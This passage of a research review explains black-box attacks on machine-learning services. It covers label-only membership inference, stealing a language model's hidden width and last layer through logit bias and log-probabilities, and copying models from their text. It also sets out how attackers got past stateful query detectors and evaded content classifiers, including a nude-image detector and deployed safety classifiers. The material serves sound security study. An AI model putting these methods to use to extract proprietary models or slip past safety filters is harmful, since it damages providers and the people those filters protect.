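Choquette-Choo and colleagues confirmed that label-only attacks still work against MemGuard, a defense that alters a model's scores. They tested the strongest possible version, which may change the scores in any way that keeps the label the same. On the purchase data, the accuracy of the attack with full scores fell from 86.1% to 50.0%, while the label-only noise attack stayed at 87.4%. On hospital stays, visited locations, census records and handwritten digits, the score-based attack also fell to 50.0%, and the label-only attack's accuracy did not change.

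A defense can also mask confidence through training. Adversarial regularization, which Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr proposed in 2018, trains the model together with a membership classifier and rewards the model when the classifier guesses wrong. Choquette-Choo and colleagues tuned this defense until the score-based attack was within three percentage points of guessing. Label-only attacks still did much better, because the model remained far more accurate on its training records than on new ones. The defense did keep label-only attacks to within three points of the gap attack, which guesses that a record was in the training set if the model classifies it correctly. When they made the defense strong enough to stop label-only attacks, it reduced accuracy on new records more than other defenses did.

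### Defenses that change labels

A provider can reduce the information that labels give an attacker only by changing some of them, which means giving some users wrong answers. *Defending Against Model Stealing Attacks with Adaptive Misinformation* (2019) separates defenses that preserve the model's accuracy from those that only keep it above a chosen level. The second kind can distort the scores more because it may change the predicted class.

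Orekondy and colleagues designed a defense against extraction that misdirects the training of the attacker's surrogate. The attacker trains the surrogate by repeatedly moving its weights in the direction that brings its scores closer to the target's. The provider alters the target's scores to maximize the angle between the direction computed from the altered scores and the direction computed from the true ones. The provider doesn't have the attacker's surrogate, so it computes both directions on its own network, and an untrained network with random weights worked best.

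To find the altered scores, the provider considers giving all the probability to one class, tries each class in turn and picks the one that misdirects the training most. It then mixes this vector with the true scores. Suppose the most misleading class for the dog photograph is fox:

| Share of the misleading vector | Dog | Wolf | Fox | Change (ℓ1) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.642 | 0.319 | 0.039 | 0 | dog |
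| 30% | 0.449 | 0.223 | 0.327 | 0.58 | dog |
| 40% | 0.385 | 0.191 | 0.423 | 0.77 | fox |

With a limit of 0.58, the label stays the same, so a label-only attacker loses nothing. With a limit of 0.77, the service labels the dog a fox, and a model trained on its labels learns that mistake. A variant called MAD-argmax requires the top class to stay the same, so a label-only attacker loses nothing against it either.

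Orekondy and colleagues report that the defense reduced the accuracy of stolen digit classifiers by 30–53% and of stolen bird classifiers by 13–28%, while lowering the target's own accuracy by 1–2%. Even that drop may be too large for a service whose customers rely on every answer. Jia and colleagues argue that losing 1% of labels may be intolerable in finance or healthcare.

The loss of accuracy can be larger in other tests. *Black-Box Dissector* (2021) tested its label-only extraction attack against two defenses of this kind. The target, a classifier of animals and vehicles, was 91.56% accurate without a defense. Prediction poisoning lowered that to 89.45% at one setting. Adaptive misinformation, which gives wrong answers mainly to inputs unlike the training data, barely reduced accuracy at its weakest setting but lowered it to 85.14% at its strongest.

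### How the original evaluation went wrong

MemGuard looked successful because the attacks in its evaluation depended on the scores it changed. Most of them had learned from undefended surrogate models that training records get very confident scores. MemGuard removes that pattern, so those attacks do no better than guessing. Choquette-Choo and colleagues point out that the evaluation did not adapt the attacks to the defense.

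Jia and colleagues tried two adapted attacks. One trained its membership classifier on altered score vectors as well as true ones, and the other rounded the scores to one decimal place to remove the small changes. Both still relied on the score vector. An attacker who knows that the scores are unreliable would naturally stop using them, but neither attack simply checked whether the model had classified the record correctly.

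The gap attack would have exposed the problem. Jia and colleagues reported the accuracies needed to calculate its success on the three models they defended:

| Data | Accuracy on training records | Accuracy on new records | Gap attack (calculated) | Best score-based attack before the defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visited locations | 100% | 60.32% | 69.8% | 81.1% |
| Hospital stays | 99.98% | 51.59% | 74.2% | 74.0% |
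| Tissue images | 99.0% | 72.0% | 63.5% | 63.3% |

On the hospital-stay and tissue-image datasets, the best score-based attack did no better than the gap attack even before MemGuard was applied. The attacks were evidently too weak to show how much the scores revealed. With MemGuard, the accuracy of every attack tested on the visited-locations dataset fell to 50%, although checking the label from a single query would have given almost 70%.

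Researchers had seen the same mistake in work on adversarial examples, where they call it gradient masking. A defense makes the model's gradient useless to the attacker but hardly moves the decision boundary, so the adversarial examples are still there. Defensive distillation, for example, stopped gradient-based attacks but not the Boundary Attack, which uses only labels. Rounding can mask gradients too. An attack that takes steps of 0.001 measures a slope of zero and fails, but one that takes larger steps might still succeed.

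Choquette-Choo and colleagues recommend running the gap attack as a routine check. If a score-based attack does significantly worse than the gap attack on a defended model, the defense is masking confidence and the evaluation overstates the protection. Similarly, by the nesting principle, a score-based extraction or evasion attack should never do worse than a label-only attack with the same number of queries. If it does, the evaluator should improve the score-based attack before drawing conclusions about the defense.

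An evaluator can also retrain the attack on surrogate models that have the same defense, since an attacker who knows about MemGuard could do the same. For rounded scores, the evaluator can repeat the attack with larger steps and with averages over noisy copies of the input. Label-only attacks still work against a defense that leaves every label unchanged, but an evaluator has to run them to find out how much they reveal about the particular model.

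## What do language-model services reveal through log-probabilities and plain text?

A language model is a classifier that runs once for every token it writes. Tokens are words or pieces of words, and a large model has tens of thousands to choose from. At each step, the model computes a logit for every possible token, softmax turns the logits into probabilities, and the service picks one token and adds it to the text. One answer can contain hundreds of these classifications, and the service can reveal a lot or very little about each.

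Services that reveal scores usually report log-probabilities, the logarithms of the probabilities. Suppose a model continues the sentence "The animal in the photograph is a" and gives dog, wolf and fox the same logits as the classifier in the first section, 3.2, 2.5 and 0.4. If every other token has negligible probability, the log-probabilities are −0.443, −1.143 and −3.243. Each is the token's logit minus the same constant, 3.643.

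Users can often change two settings, temperature and logit bias. The service divides all the logits by the temperature before softmax. At zero, it always picks the token with the highest logit, and at higher temperatures the probabilities become more even. With logit bias, the user adds a chosen number to the logit of a particular token. Developers use it to keep a word out of the answers or to steer the model toward a fixed set of replies.

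| Form of output | What the user gets at this step | Counterpart for a classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All logits | dog 3.2, wolf 2.5, fox 0.4 and every other token | Logits |
| Top-2 log-probabilities | dog −0.443, wolf −1.143 | Top-2 scores |
| Log-probability of the chosen token | dog −0.443 | Top-1 score, if the service chose the likeliest token |
| Text at temperature 0 | dog | Single label |
| Text at temperature 1 | dog in 64% of answers, wolf in 32%, fox in 4% | Label drawn at random according to the scores |

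Some systems return less than a token. In February 2026, researchers reported that one bit per query, flagged or not flagged, was enough for an automated attack on deployed safety classifiers, although the attack set off many flags.

### Why the logits reveal the size of the network

By the time a language model reaches its last layer, it has condensed the whole text into a list of h numbers, the hidden state. The number h is the model's hidden width. Companies often keep it secret, because it hints at how large the whole model is. The last layer multiplies the hidden state by a matrix W, which has one row of h weights for each token:

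z = W · g(p)

Here p is the prompt, g(p) is the hidden state and z is the list of logits. The hidden state usually has a few thousand dimensions and the vocabulary is many times larger, so the logits cannot all vary independently.

A toy model has a hidden width of two and a vocabulary of four tokens. The rows of W are (1, 0) for dog, (0, 1) for wolf, (1, 1) for fox and (2, −1) for cat.

| Prompt | Hidden state | dog | wolf | fox | cat |
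|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| B | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| C | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

An attacker who sees only the logits can notice that row C is twice row A plus row B. Any further prompt would also give a mixture of rows A and B. The rank of the table is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a mixture of the others. Here the rank is two, which is the hidden width.

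Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this to attack commercial models:

1. The attacker sends more than h random prompts and collects the logits for each. If h is unknown, the attacker keeps adding prompts until the rank stops rising.
2. The attacker stacks the lists of logits into a matrix and computes its singular values, which measure how far the lists spread out in each independent direction. With exact arithmetic, only h of them would differ from zero.
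3. Rounding makes the others tiny instead of zero, so the attacker looks for the largest drop from one singular value to the next. The position of the drop is the hidden width.

On five of six open models, the estimate was off by at most one. For GPT-2 Small, the attack gave 757 instead of 768 because the model uses only 757 independent directions at its default precision.

The attacker can also split the matrix into candidates for W and the hidden states. This recovers W only up to an unknown h-by-h matrix, because a model that mixed the numbers in its hidden state differently and undid the mixing in the last layer would give the same answers. For the open model LLaMA 7B, with 32,000 tokens and a width of 4,096, W holds about 131 million weights, or 2% of the model. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to go beyond this layer, because the layers before it are not linear.

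### Reading hidden logits with a bias

Carlini and colleagues knew of no production service that returned all logits, but in 2024 several returned the top few log-probabilities and accepted a logit bias. A large bias brings any token into the list. Suppose the service returns the top two and the attacker wants to know about "fox". The attacker adds 5 to its logit, and the service now returns −0.153 for fox and −2.353 for dog. Subtracting gives the difference between the original logits:

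z_i − z_R = y_i − y_R − B

Here y is the returned log-probability, B is the bias, i is the token of interest and R is a reference token without a bias. In the example, −0.153 + 2.353 − 5 is −2.8, which is 0.4 minus 3.2. Softmax subtracts the same constant for both tokens, so it cancels.

With a top-5 list, the reference token takes one place, so each query reveals four logits. To find only the model's width, h, the attacker needs the logits of slightly more than h tokens. For a model with a width of 4,096 and a vocabulary of 100,000, this takes about 4.2 million queries, while recovering the whole last layer takes about 102 million. Carlini and colleagues reduced the number of queries further by using the bias to make the model repeat one token many times, so that each repetition gave another set of log-probabilities.

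The attack survives much tighter limits. Suppose the service returns only the top log-probability and allows no bias except −1. The attacker queries once without a bias and gets −0.443 for dog. With a bias of −1 on "wolf", dog becomes slightly more likely and its log-probability rises to −0.218. The size of the rise depends on how likely "wolf" was:

p_wolf = (exp(y_top − y′_top) − 1) / (1/e − 1)

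Here y_top and y′_top are the log-probabilities before and after the bias. The formula gives 0.319, the correct probability. Small numerical errors matter more in this version, because the attacker has to calculate the answer from a tiny change in log-probability.

### Searching without log-probabilities

If the service returns only text, the attacker can still use the bias to measure the difference between two tokens' log-probabilities. At temperature zero, the answer is "dog" until the bias on "fox" exceeds 2.8. The attacker can find this threshold with a binary search, as used earlier to locate a decision boundary. Starting from the range 0 to 8, the attacker tries 4 (fox), 2 (dog), 3 (fox), 2.5 (dog), 2.75 (dog) and 2.875 (fox). These six queries show that the difference is between 2.75 and 2.875.

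If the service also reports the top token's ordinary log-probability, −0.443, the attacker can subtract 2.8 to get −3.243, the log-probability of "fox". This version therefore still works when a service stops the bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports.

An attacker who searches for one token's logit at a time uses little of the information in each answer. In 2024, OpenAI's API let users bias up to 300 tokens at once. When the model outputs one of these tokens, the attacker learns that its biased logit is at least as high as each of the others'. The search is fastest when the attacker sets the biases so that the model is about equally likely to output any of the tokens. Carlini and colleagues compared the methods by how many bits of each recovered logit were correct.

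| Method | Log-probabilities needed | Correct bits | Queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference token and large bias | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 |
| All five places used for new tokens | Top 5 | 11.5 | 0.64 |
| Bias of −1 | Top 1 | 6.1 | 1.0 |
| Binary search, one token at a time | None | 7.2 | 10.0 |
| Many tokens at once, biases at the middle of each range | None | 15.7 | 5.4 |
| Many tokens at once, all equally likely to win | None | 18.0 | 3.7 |

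Using all five places for new tokens should take 0.2 queries per logit, but the attacker has to repeat queries because the calculation subtracts nearly equal numbers.

The last method uses close to the fewest queries possible. An answer that names one of 300 tokens carries at most 8.2 bits of information. If a logit can lie anywhere in a range of 100 and the attacker wants it to 18 binary places, any method needs at least about three queries per logit on average. With the log-probabilities hidden, the best attack needed about 15 times as many queries.

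### Prices, and what the providers changed

OpenAI gave permission for tests on five of its models and confirmed that the widths were correct.

| Model | Hidden width | Price of finding the width | Price of the last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
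| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

Carlini and colleagues extracted the last layer of only two models, ada and babbage. They also found the widths of the GPT-3.5 models but withheld them at OpenAI's request. No one had previously extracted exact weights from a commercial language model, though the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layers.

After Carlini and colleagues reported the attack, OpenAI stopped the logit bias from influencing the log-probabilities that its API returns. Google also changed its API to make the attack harder or more expensive. Removing the logit bias would stop all the versions above, but developers would lose a useful tool. The researchers suggested replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, which would serve some of the same purposes. Storing the model's weights at lower precision did not help, as the attack found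 the width of LLaMA 7B just as easily with 8-bit or 4-bit weights.

### The output space as a fingerprint

Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024), in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, found the same weakness independently. They collected nearly 6,000 full outputs from gpt-3.5-turbo in February 2024. The singular values dropped between positions 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because designers usually choose powers of two and faulty outputs can only make the width look larger. Open models with that width have about seven billion weights, though a model that uses only some of its weights for each token could have far more.

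The set of all outputs that a model can produce also identifies it. In the toy example, every output is a mixture of rows A and B, and a model with different weights in its last layer would produce different mixtures. Finlayson and colleagues compared successive versions of a small open model and found that an output from one version did not fit the set of the version before or after it. Customers could use this to detect silent changes. If a service's outputs change but still fit the old set, the provider has probably changed a hidden instruction or retrained only the earlier layers. If the set changes, the provider has changed the last layer too. An outsider could also catch a company that sells an open model as its own.

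Once the attacker knows the space, they need only a small share of the logits for each new output and can calculate the rest. Suppose the toy model gives dog a logit of 4 and wolf a logit of 3 for a new prompt. The only combination of rows A and B that fits both values is their sum, so fox must have 7 and cat 5. For a real model, the attacker needs about 4,096 logits instead of 100,000.

Finlayson and colleagues estimate that finding the space of a model's possible outputs costs $512 with top-5 log-probabilities and $16,384 with binary search alone. The second figure appears to assume eight queries per token, but halving a range of 100 down to a millionth takes 27, which would raise the price to about $55,000. With the faster search by Carlini and colleagues, it would cost about $7,600, although at lower precision. Someone has to pay only once and can then publish the result for others to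 use, which weakens the argument that hiding log-probabilities makes extraction too expensive.

Full outputs also help attackers recover instructions that a company hides from users. In *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (2025), the attacker works out the hidden prompt from the log-probabilities of a fixed set of tokens at each step of the answer. The set needs only as many tokens as the model has hidden dimensions.

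### What services return in 2026

Sources from 2026 disagree on how much access providers have withdrawn. Ellis, Wang and colleagues write in *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural Properties with Restrictive API Access* (2026) that most commercial providers now return only the log-probability of each chosen token and no longer accept a logit bias.

In a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user reported that GPT-5.4 returned the top 20 log-probabilities, but the same request to the smaller GPT-5.4-mini failed without a clear explanation.

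Whether a service returns log-probabilities can also depend on how the model is used. Many recent models write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, and according to a post in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, OpenAI has offered no log-probabilities for such models since o1-preview. Users of later models could get them by switching the reasoning off. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer who did this received log-probabilities for ordinary answers but an empty list when the answer had to follow a fixed format. The developer wanted to measure confidence when sorting items into categories, which is a common and harmless use.

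These reports come from users, not official documentation, and cover particular models, none later than GPT-5.4. They show that one company's services can return anything from plain text to 20 log-probabilities, depending on the model and its settings, so an attacker would have to test each model separately.

Even 20 log-probabilities can reveal details of the input that the answer never mentions. *What do your logits know?* (2026) trained small classifiers to predict such details from a model's highest logits. Classifiers given only the top 20 did better than chance after training on as few as 100 examples, but they were less accurate than those given more logits.

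### Attacks under the newer limits

Ellis and colleagues tried to find the hidden width when the service reveals only the log-probability of the token it picks and accepts no bias. In this setting, an attacker learns an unlikely token's log-probability only when the model samples that token. To make unlikely tokens appear sooner, they set the temperature to 2, the highest that most services allow, and used prompts of mixed scripts, emoji and symbols, which make the next token less predictable. They repeated each prompt many times and kept only the tokens that had appeared for every prompt. This gave a complete table of log-probabilities, and they estimated its rank.

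In tests on 32 open models, the method found the exact width of four and came within 10% on 12, with an average error of 23%. The estimated width and the time the service took to start answering were also used to estimate the number of layers and weights. For models with more than three billion weights, these estimates were off by about 53% on average.

The method needs more than 200 billion tokens for models with billions of weights. At $1 per million tokens, estimating the number this way would cost over $200,000, whereas finding it exactly for GPT-3.5 cost $200 to $800. Withdrawing the bias and the top-k list did not prevent the attack, but it made the attack much more expensive and less accurate.

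Where a logit bias is still available, text can reveal the logits' common level, which even a full list of log-probabilities does not reveal because softmax removes it. Chen and Gong (2026) found in *Logit Leakage through Floating-Point Bias Addition* that rounding reveals this level. A 32-bit floating-point number has a fixed number of significant digits, so the gap between neighboring numbers doubles at every power of two. Between 4 and 8, the gap is about 0.0000005, and between 8 and 16 it is twice that. When the service adds a bias to a logit, it rounds the sum to the nearest available number, so the rounding depends on how large the logit was.

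The attacker can detect this rounding by checking which of two tokens the service returns. Chen and Gong recovered a pair of logits exactly with at most 52 queries when the attacker knew the range they could lie in. The attacker can then calculate every other logit from the differences. A provider can stop this leak by subtracting the largest logit from all of them before it adds the bias. In a separate experiment, Chen and Gong recovered the last layer of a small model from returned tokens alone, again up to an unknown mixing matrix.

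Text generated without logit bias can still indicate a model's size. Ellis and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Li that asks a model obscure factual questions. A model has to store such facts in its weights, so the share of correct answers suggests how many weights it has. The attacker calibrates this estimate on open models of known size.

### Text as a series of samples

When a service picks tokens at random according to their probabilities, an attacker can estimate those hidden probabilities by sending the same prompt repeatedly and counting the answers, as with a classifier that returns random labels. After 10,000 answers, the estimated probability of "fox" would be 0.039, with a standard error of 0.002, about 5% of the estimate. One query that uses a bias and returns log-probabilities gives the same number almost exactly. For a token with a probability of one in a million, the attacker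 would need about a million answers to see it once.

A higher temperature makes rare tokens appear more often. At a temperature of 2, the probabilities for dog, wolf and fox become 0.51, 0.36 and 0.13, so "fox" appears three times as often. The attacker can undo this by taking the logarithm of the ratio of fox to dog, 0.126/0.512, and multiplying by 2, which gives −2.8 again.

A long answer usually contains only one sample from each of many different distributions, because each added token changes what is likely to come next. Such an answer gives a poor estimate of any particular score, but it is good enough for attacks that combine weak evidence from many positions, such as membership inference and copying.

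### Membership inference from text

Score-based membership inference on a language model usually starts from the perplexity of a text:

perplexity = exp(−(average log-probability of the text's tokens))

A low perplexity means the model assigned high probability to the tokens in a text, which suggests the text was in its training data. To compute perplexity, the attacker needs the log-probability of each actual token, even where the model would have generated a different one.

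He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models*, first tried attacks that change some words at the beginning of a text and check whether the model still continues it the same way. These attacks did barely better than guessing. A large model typically sees each training text only once or a few times, so its answers are not noticeably more stable on training texts than on other texts. Changing a single word can also change the next token whether or not the text was in the training data.

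The PETAL attack estimates the missing log-probabilities from how close in meaning the model's words are to the real text. If the real text continues with "wolf" and the model writes "fox", it probably assigned "wolf" a fairly high probability, whereas "Tuesday" would suggest a lower one.

1. The attacker runs the text through an open surrogate model, GPT-2 XL. At each position, the attacker notes the token that the surrogate would write, how similar in meaning it is to the real token, and the real token's log-probability.
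2. The attacker fits a straight line that converts similarity into log-probability.
3. The attacker sends the target model every beginning of the text in turn and keeps only the first token of each answer. Later tokens are less useful, because one wrong guess leads the model away from the original text.
4. The attacker uses the line to turn the target's similarities into estimated log-probabilities, then calculates the perplexity.

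Suppose the line estimates log-probability as 5 × similarity − 6, and the target's guesses for three tokens have similarities of 1, 0.6 and 0.2. The estimated log-probabilities are −1, −3 and −5. Their average is −3, so the estimated perplexity is exp(3), or about 20.

He and colleagues tested the attacks on Pythia-6.9B, an open model, with two collections of texts, WikiMIA and MIMIR. WikiMIA treats Wikipedia articles on older events as training texts and articles on newer events as texts outside the training data. MIMIR takes both groups from the same sources, so they are harder to tell apart.

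| Attack | Output needed | WikiMIA, AUC | WikiMIA, members found at 1% false positives | MIMIR, average AUC | MIMIR, members found at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Log-probabilities | 0.64 | 6.2% | 0.70 | 16.9% |
| Least likely tokens only | Log-probabilities | 0.66 | 8.8% | 0.64 | 8.3% |
| Changed wording (translation and back) | Text | 0.51 | 1.0% | 0.55 | 5.7% |
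| PETAL | Text | 0.64 | 4.9% | 0.67 | 14.4% |

PETAL comes close to the perplexity attack without any log-probabilities, but both are weak. At the rates measured on WikiMIA, PETAL would correctly flag 49 of 1,000 training texts and wrongly flag 100 of 10,000 others. Results also vary greatly with the type of text. On MIMIR, the AUC was 0.87 for computer code and 0.85 for mathematics problems, but only 0.54 for general web pages.

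The WikiMIA results may owe little to memorization. One score-based attack corrects for each text's difficulty by comparing the target's perplexity with that of GPT-2 XL. Its AUC was 0.50 on Pythia and lower on the three other models. Because this correction left no useful signal, the perplexity attack was probably detecting differences between older and newer articles.

PETAL has a related weakness, because part of its score comes from its surrogate model, GPT-2, which carries no information about the target's training data. PETAL fits a separate line for each text, and a fitted line always passes through the average of its points. The estimate is therefore GPT-2's average log-probability plus a correction for how the target's predictions differ from GPT-2's.

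He and colleagues also attacked two commercial models, reaching an AUC of 0.67 on GPT-3.5-Turbo-Instruct and 0.61 on Gemini 1.5 Flash. Neither company had disclosed its training data, so the researchers had to infer from the articles' dates which ones the models had probably seen. They put the cost of testing a 128-token text at $0.003.

Data used for fine-tuning, a second round of training on a smaller collection, is easier to detect because the model usually sees it more often. On a version of LLaMA that its developer had fine-tuned on medical conversations, PETAL, which works without log-probabilities, reached an AUC of 0.87 and found 20.7% of members at a false-positive rate of 1%. The perplexity attack, which uses them, reached 0.86 and found 19.2%. For a company that fine-tunes a model on its customers' records, withholding log-probabilities would therefore have given almost no protection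 against this kind of attack.

### Copying a model from its text

An attacker can copy a language model by collecting its answers to many prompts and training a surrogate to predict each next token, which serves as a label. Sampled tokens are better training data than a classifier's top label because less likely tokens sometimes appear too.

Take the half-trained surrogate from the earlier example, which gives dog, wolf and fox scores of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, while the target's probabilities are 0.642, 0.319 and 0.039. Each token in the target's text pushes the surrogate's logits as follows:

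| Token in the target's text | How often | Push on dog | Push on wolf | Push on fox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 64.2% | +0.500 | −0.300 | −0.200 |
| wolf | 31.9% | −0.500 | +0.700 | −0.200 |
| fox | 3.9% | −0.500 | −0.300 | +0.800 |
| Average push | | +0.142 | +0.019 | −0.161 |

Averaged over many tokens sampled at temperature 1, the surrogate's training update equals the one the target's full scores would give, so sampled text trains the surrogate toward the same result as log-probabilities. The attacker needs more text, however, because updates from individual tokens often point in the wrong direction. At temperature zero, only the most likely token would appear in each context, and the surrogate would learn to give it a probability of 1.

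Hiding log-probabilities slows copying but cannot prevent it as long as the service sells its text. Carlini and colleagues left open whether extracting a layer poses a greater threat than this kind of copying.

Reasoning text is especially useful for copying a model. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 800 tokens of reasoning and then writes a short answer, the answer alone gives the surrogate only a few tokens to learn from and none of the steps. A provider can leave the attacker with less to imitate by withholding the reasoning or showing only a summary. The final answers remain as useful as before, and the attacker can also learn from any summary. The reasoning may not stay hidden, however. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) reports recovering it for many models from sessions that users had published online. The recovered reasoning included secret API keys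 that users had typed in.

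## What does hiding scores still achieve, and which defenses work whatever the model returns?

Hiding scores makes many attacks slower and more expensive because they need more queries. How much this helps depends on how efficient label-only attacks are and on how the provider responds to the extra queries. A provider can also train the model to reveal less about its training records or to resist small changes to its inputs, and this protection holds whether the service returns logits or labels.

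### What the extra queries cost

In the tests by Ilyas and colleagues described earlier, the median targeted attack took 11,550 queries with full scores and about 234 times as many with only labels. At Clarifai's 2018 price, hiding the scores would have raised the cost of attacking 100 images from about $2,800 to $648,000.

Hiding scores also slows the attacker. If a service accepts 1,000 queries a day from each account, the median attack through one account takes 12 days with full scores and more than seven years with labels only.

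But the factor of 234 describes one method from 2018, and later attacks that stay close to the decision boundary need far fewer extra queries. At the same price, the median untargeted attack with ADBA-md would cost 66 cents, so hiding scores could add no more than that to the attacker's cost. Hiding scores does more to stop targeted attacks, in which the attacker needs one particular wrong answer, because these are still much harder with labels alone.

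Attackers can get around a limit on queries per account by opening more accounts. With 100 accounts, the seven-year attack takes 27 days. For this reason, Choquette-Choo and colleagues considered query limits a poor defense against membership inference.

### Looking for similar queries

Extra queries also give the provider more chances to notice an attack. An attacker searching for an adversarial example sends long runs of nearly identical images, which most customers have no reason to do. A stateful defense stores past queries and compares each new one with them.

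Chen, Carlini and Wagner proposed an early version in 2019 that banned the account behind a suspicious series of queries. In *Blacklight* (2020), Li, Shan and colleagues tested it on small color photographs and found that it caught attackers about once every 52 queries. After each detection it cleared its records, so the attacker could continue from another account. At that rate, the median attacks by Ilyas and colleagues would use up about 220 accounts with full scores and 52,000 with labels only. Hiding scores is valuable alongside such a detector, because 220 accounts are much easier to get than 52,000.

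Li and colleagues designed Blacklight to counter attackers who use many accounts. It compares each query with those of all users and rejects any that match, instead of banning anyone.

1. The provider rounds the brightness values coarsely, in steps of 50 levels, so that most tiny changes disappear.
2. The provider slides a window along the rounded values, 20 at a time for small photographs. A one-way hash function, mixed with a secret random value, turns the contents of each window into a number that an attacker cannot predict.
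3. The provider keeps 50 of these numbers, chosen by size, as the image's fingerprint.
4. If more than 25 of them match the fingerprint of any stored query, the provider rejects the new query.

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values and 3,053 windows. Changing one value affects at most 20 windows, so on average fewer than one of the 50 numbers in the fingerprint changes.

Li and colleagues tested a detector called Blacklight against five attacks on four image classifiers. Blacklight detected every attack, usually within seven queries, and raised false alarms on fewer than 0.1% of ordinary images. No attack succeeded within 100,000 queries. On ImageNet, Blacklight caught the NES attack after three queries when the attacker had scores and after six when the attacker had only labels. Hiding scores therefore adds little when a detector is this sensitive.

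The provider has to clear the stored fingerprints periodically, for example once a day. An attacker could stop at each rejection and resume after the next reset, but Li and colleagues calculated that even the fastest attack would then take about three years.

### How attackers got past the detectors

A rejection is also output, because it shows the attacker that two queries were too similar. Feng, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure*, used this information to adapt six existing attacks, which they tested against Blacklight and three other stateful defenses. The best attack's success rate on each defense rose from almost 0% to almost 100%, and the added queries would have cost $1 to $18.

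Scores still made a difference in some of these tests. The table shows targeted attacks on classifiers that Blacklight protected.

| Adapted attack | Output needed | ImageNet: success | ImageNet: average queries | Faces: success | Faces: average queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NES | Scores | 100% | 10,551 | 100% | 7,719 |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 50% | 27,620 | 77% | 31,512 |
| QEBA, a variant of HopSkipJump | Label | 50% | 37,924 | 93% | 8,931 |

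The averages count only successful attacks. The comparison is rough because NES used an ℓ∞ limit and the other two used an ℓ2 limit. For untargeted attacks, labels were enough. SurFree, a label-only attack, succeeded on 93% of ImageNet images with about 1,000 queries.

Newer detectors then claimed to stop the adapted attacks completely. Ali, Azad and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, tested three of them and defeated all three to varying degrees:

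| Detector | What it looks for | Images | ℓ∞ limit | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GWAD | Typical patterns in the changes between queries | Small photographs | 0.01 | 63.8% |
| GWAD | Same | Small photographs | 0.05 | 99.8% |
| QPA | Suspicious groups of similar queries | ImageNet | 0.05 | 67.5% |
| QPA | Same | ImageNet | 0.09 | 96.0% |
| AdvQDet | Similar images, as judged by a specially trained network | ImageNet | 0.05 | 39.0% |
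| AdvQDet | Same | ImageNet | 0.09 | 75.5% |

QPA's original evaluation relied mostly on attacks with an ℓ2 limit. Ali and colleagues found that Square Attack succeeded on only 1% of images under such a limit, but that the ordinary version succeeded on 32.5% under an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05. For the ImageNet results in the table, they let the attacker restart several times, as an attacker could after the provider cleared its records.

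AdvQDet resisted attacks best, but it confused similar images from different classes. At one setting, 91% of the pictures of a 30 speed-limit sign triggered a false alarm, and at a more lenient setting 32% did. After an alarm, AdvQDet returns the stored answer for the most similar earlier image, so a customer could receive the label of a different sign. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* describes this conflict between catching attacks and avoiding false alarms as fundamental. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) gives the example of security-camera stills, which resemble one another even when no one is attacking.

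Randomly cropping and resizing each input reduced the success rate of the strongest attack on AdvQDet from 75.5% to 49.0%. All of these attacks used scores, and Ali and colleagues left label-only versions to future work, so it is unclear how much protection hiding scores would add to the newest detectors.

These detectors help less against extraction and membership inference. Knockoff Nets, for example, uses thousands of unrelated photographs to copy a model, and OSLO tests a record with a single query.

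### When a query has consequences

Many classifiers exist to block something, such as malware or nude images. An attacker who uploads a forbidden image to a social network risks losing the account each time the classifier recognizes it. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, therefore count flagged queries separately:

cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

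Here c_0 is the basic cost of any query and c_flagged is the extra cost of one that the classifier flags. By one estimate, based on the published rules of Facebook and Twitter, a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Facebook, for example, let users upload 1,000 photographs to one album but blocked them from posting for a day after seven violations.

Existing label-only attacks do badly on this measure because at least half of their queries return the label the attacker wants to avoid. On ImageNet, RayS used a median of 328 queries, and 244 of them returned that label.

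Debenedetti and colleagues reduced the number of flagged queries by changing how the attacker measures the distance to the boundary. A binary search to a precision of 0.001 takes about ten queries, and roughly five get flagged. An attacker who approaches from the permitted side in steps of 0.001 may need 1,000 queries, but only the last one crosses the boundary and gets flagged.

They tested a version of RayS built on this idea against a commercial detector of nude images. Ordinary RayS needed 225 queries, of which 172 were flagged, and the new version needed 311, of which 79 were flagged. If the attacker abandons each account after seven violations, ordinary RayS uses up 25 accounts and the new version 12. At Clarifai's price, the 225 queries for ordinary RayS would cost 54 cents. If each flagged query cost a further $2.40, or 1,000 times the basic price, the total for ordinary RayS would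 be about $413.

The reduction in flagged queries is less practical under an ℓ2 limit, where the new attacks made 350 to 1,420 times as many unflagged queries. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that these attacks can send millions of unflagged queries for every hundred flagged ones, which is also expensive. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) adds that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender.

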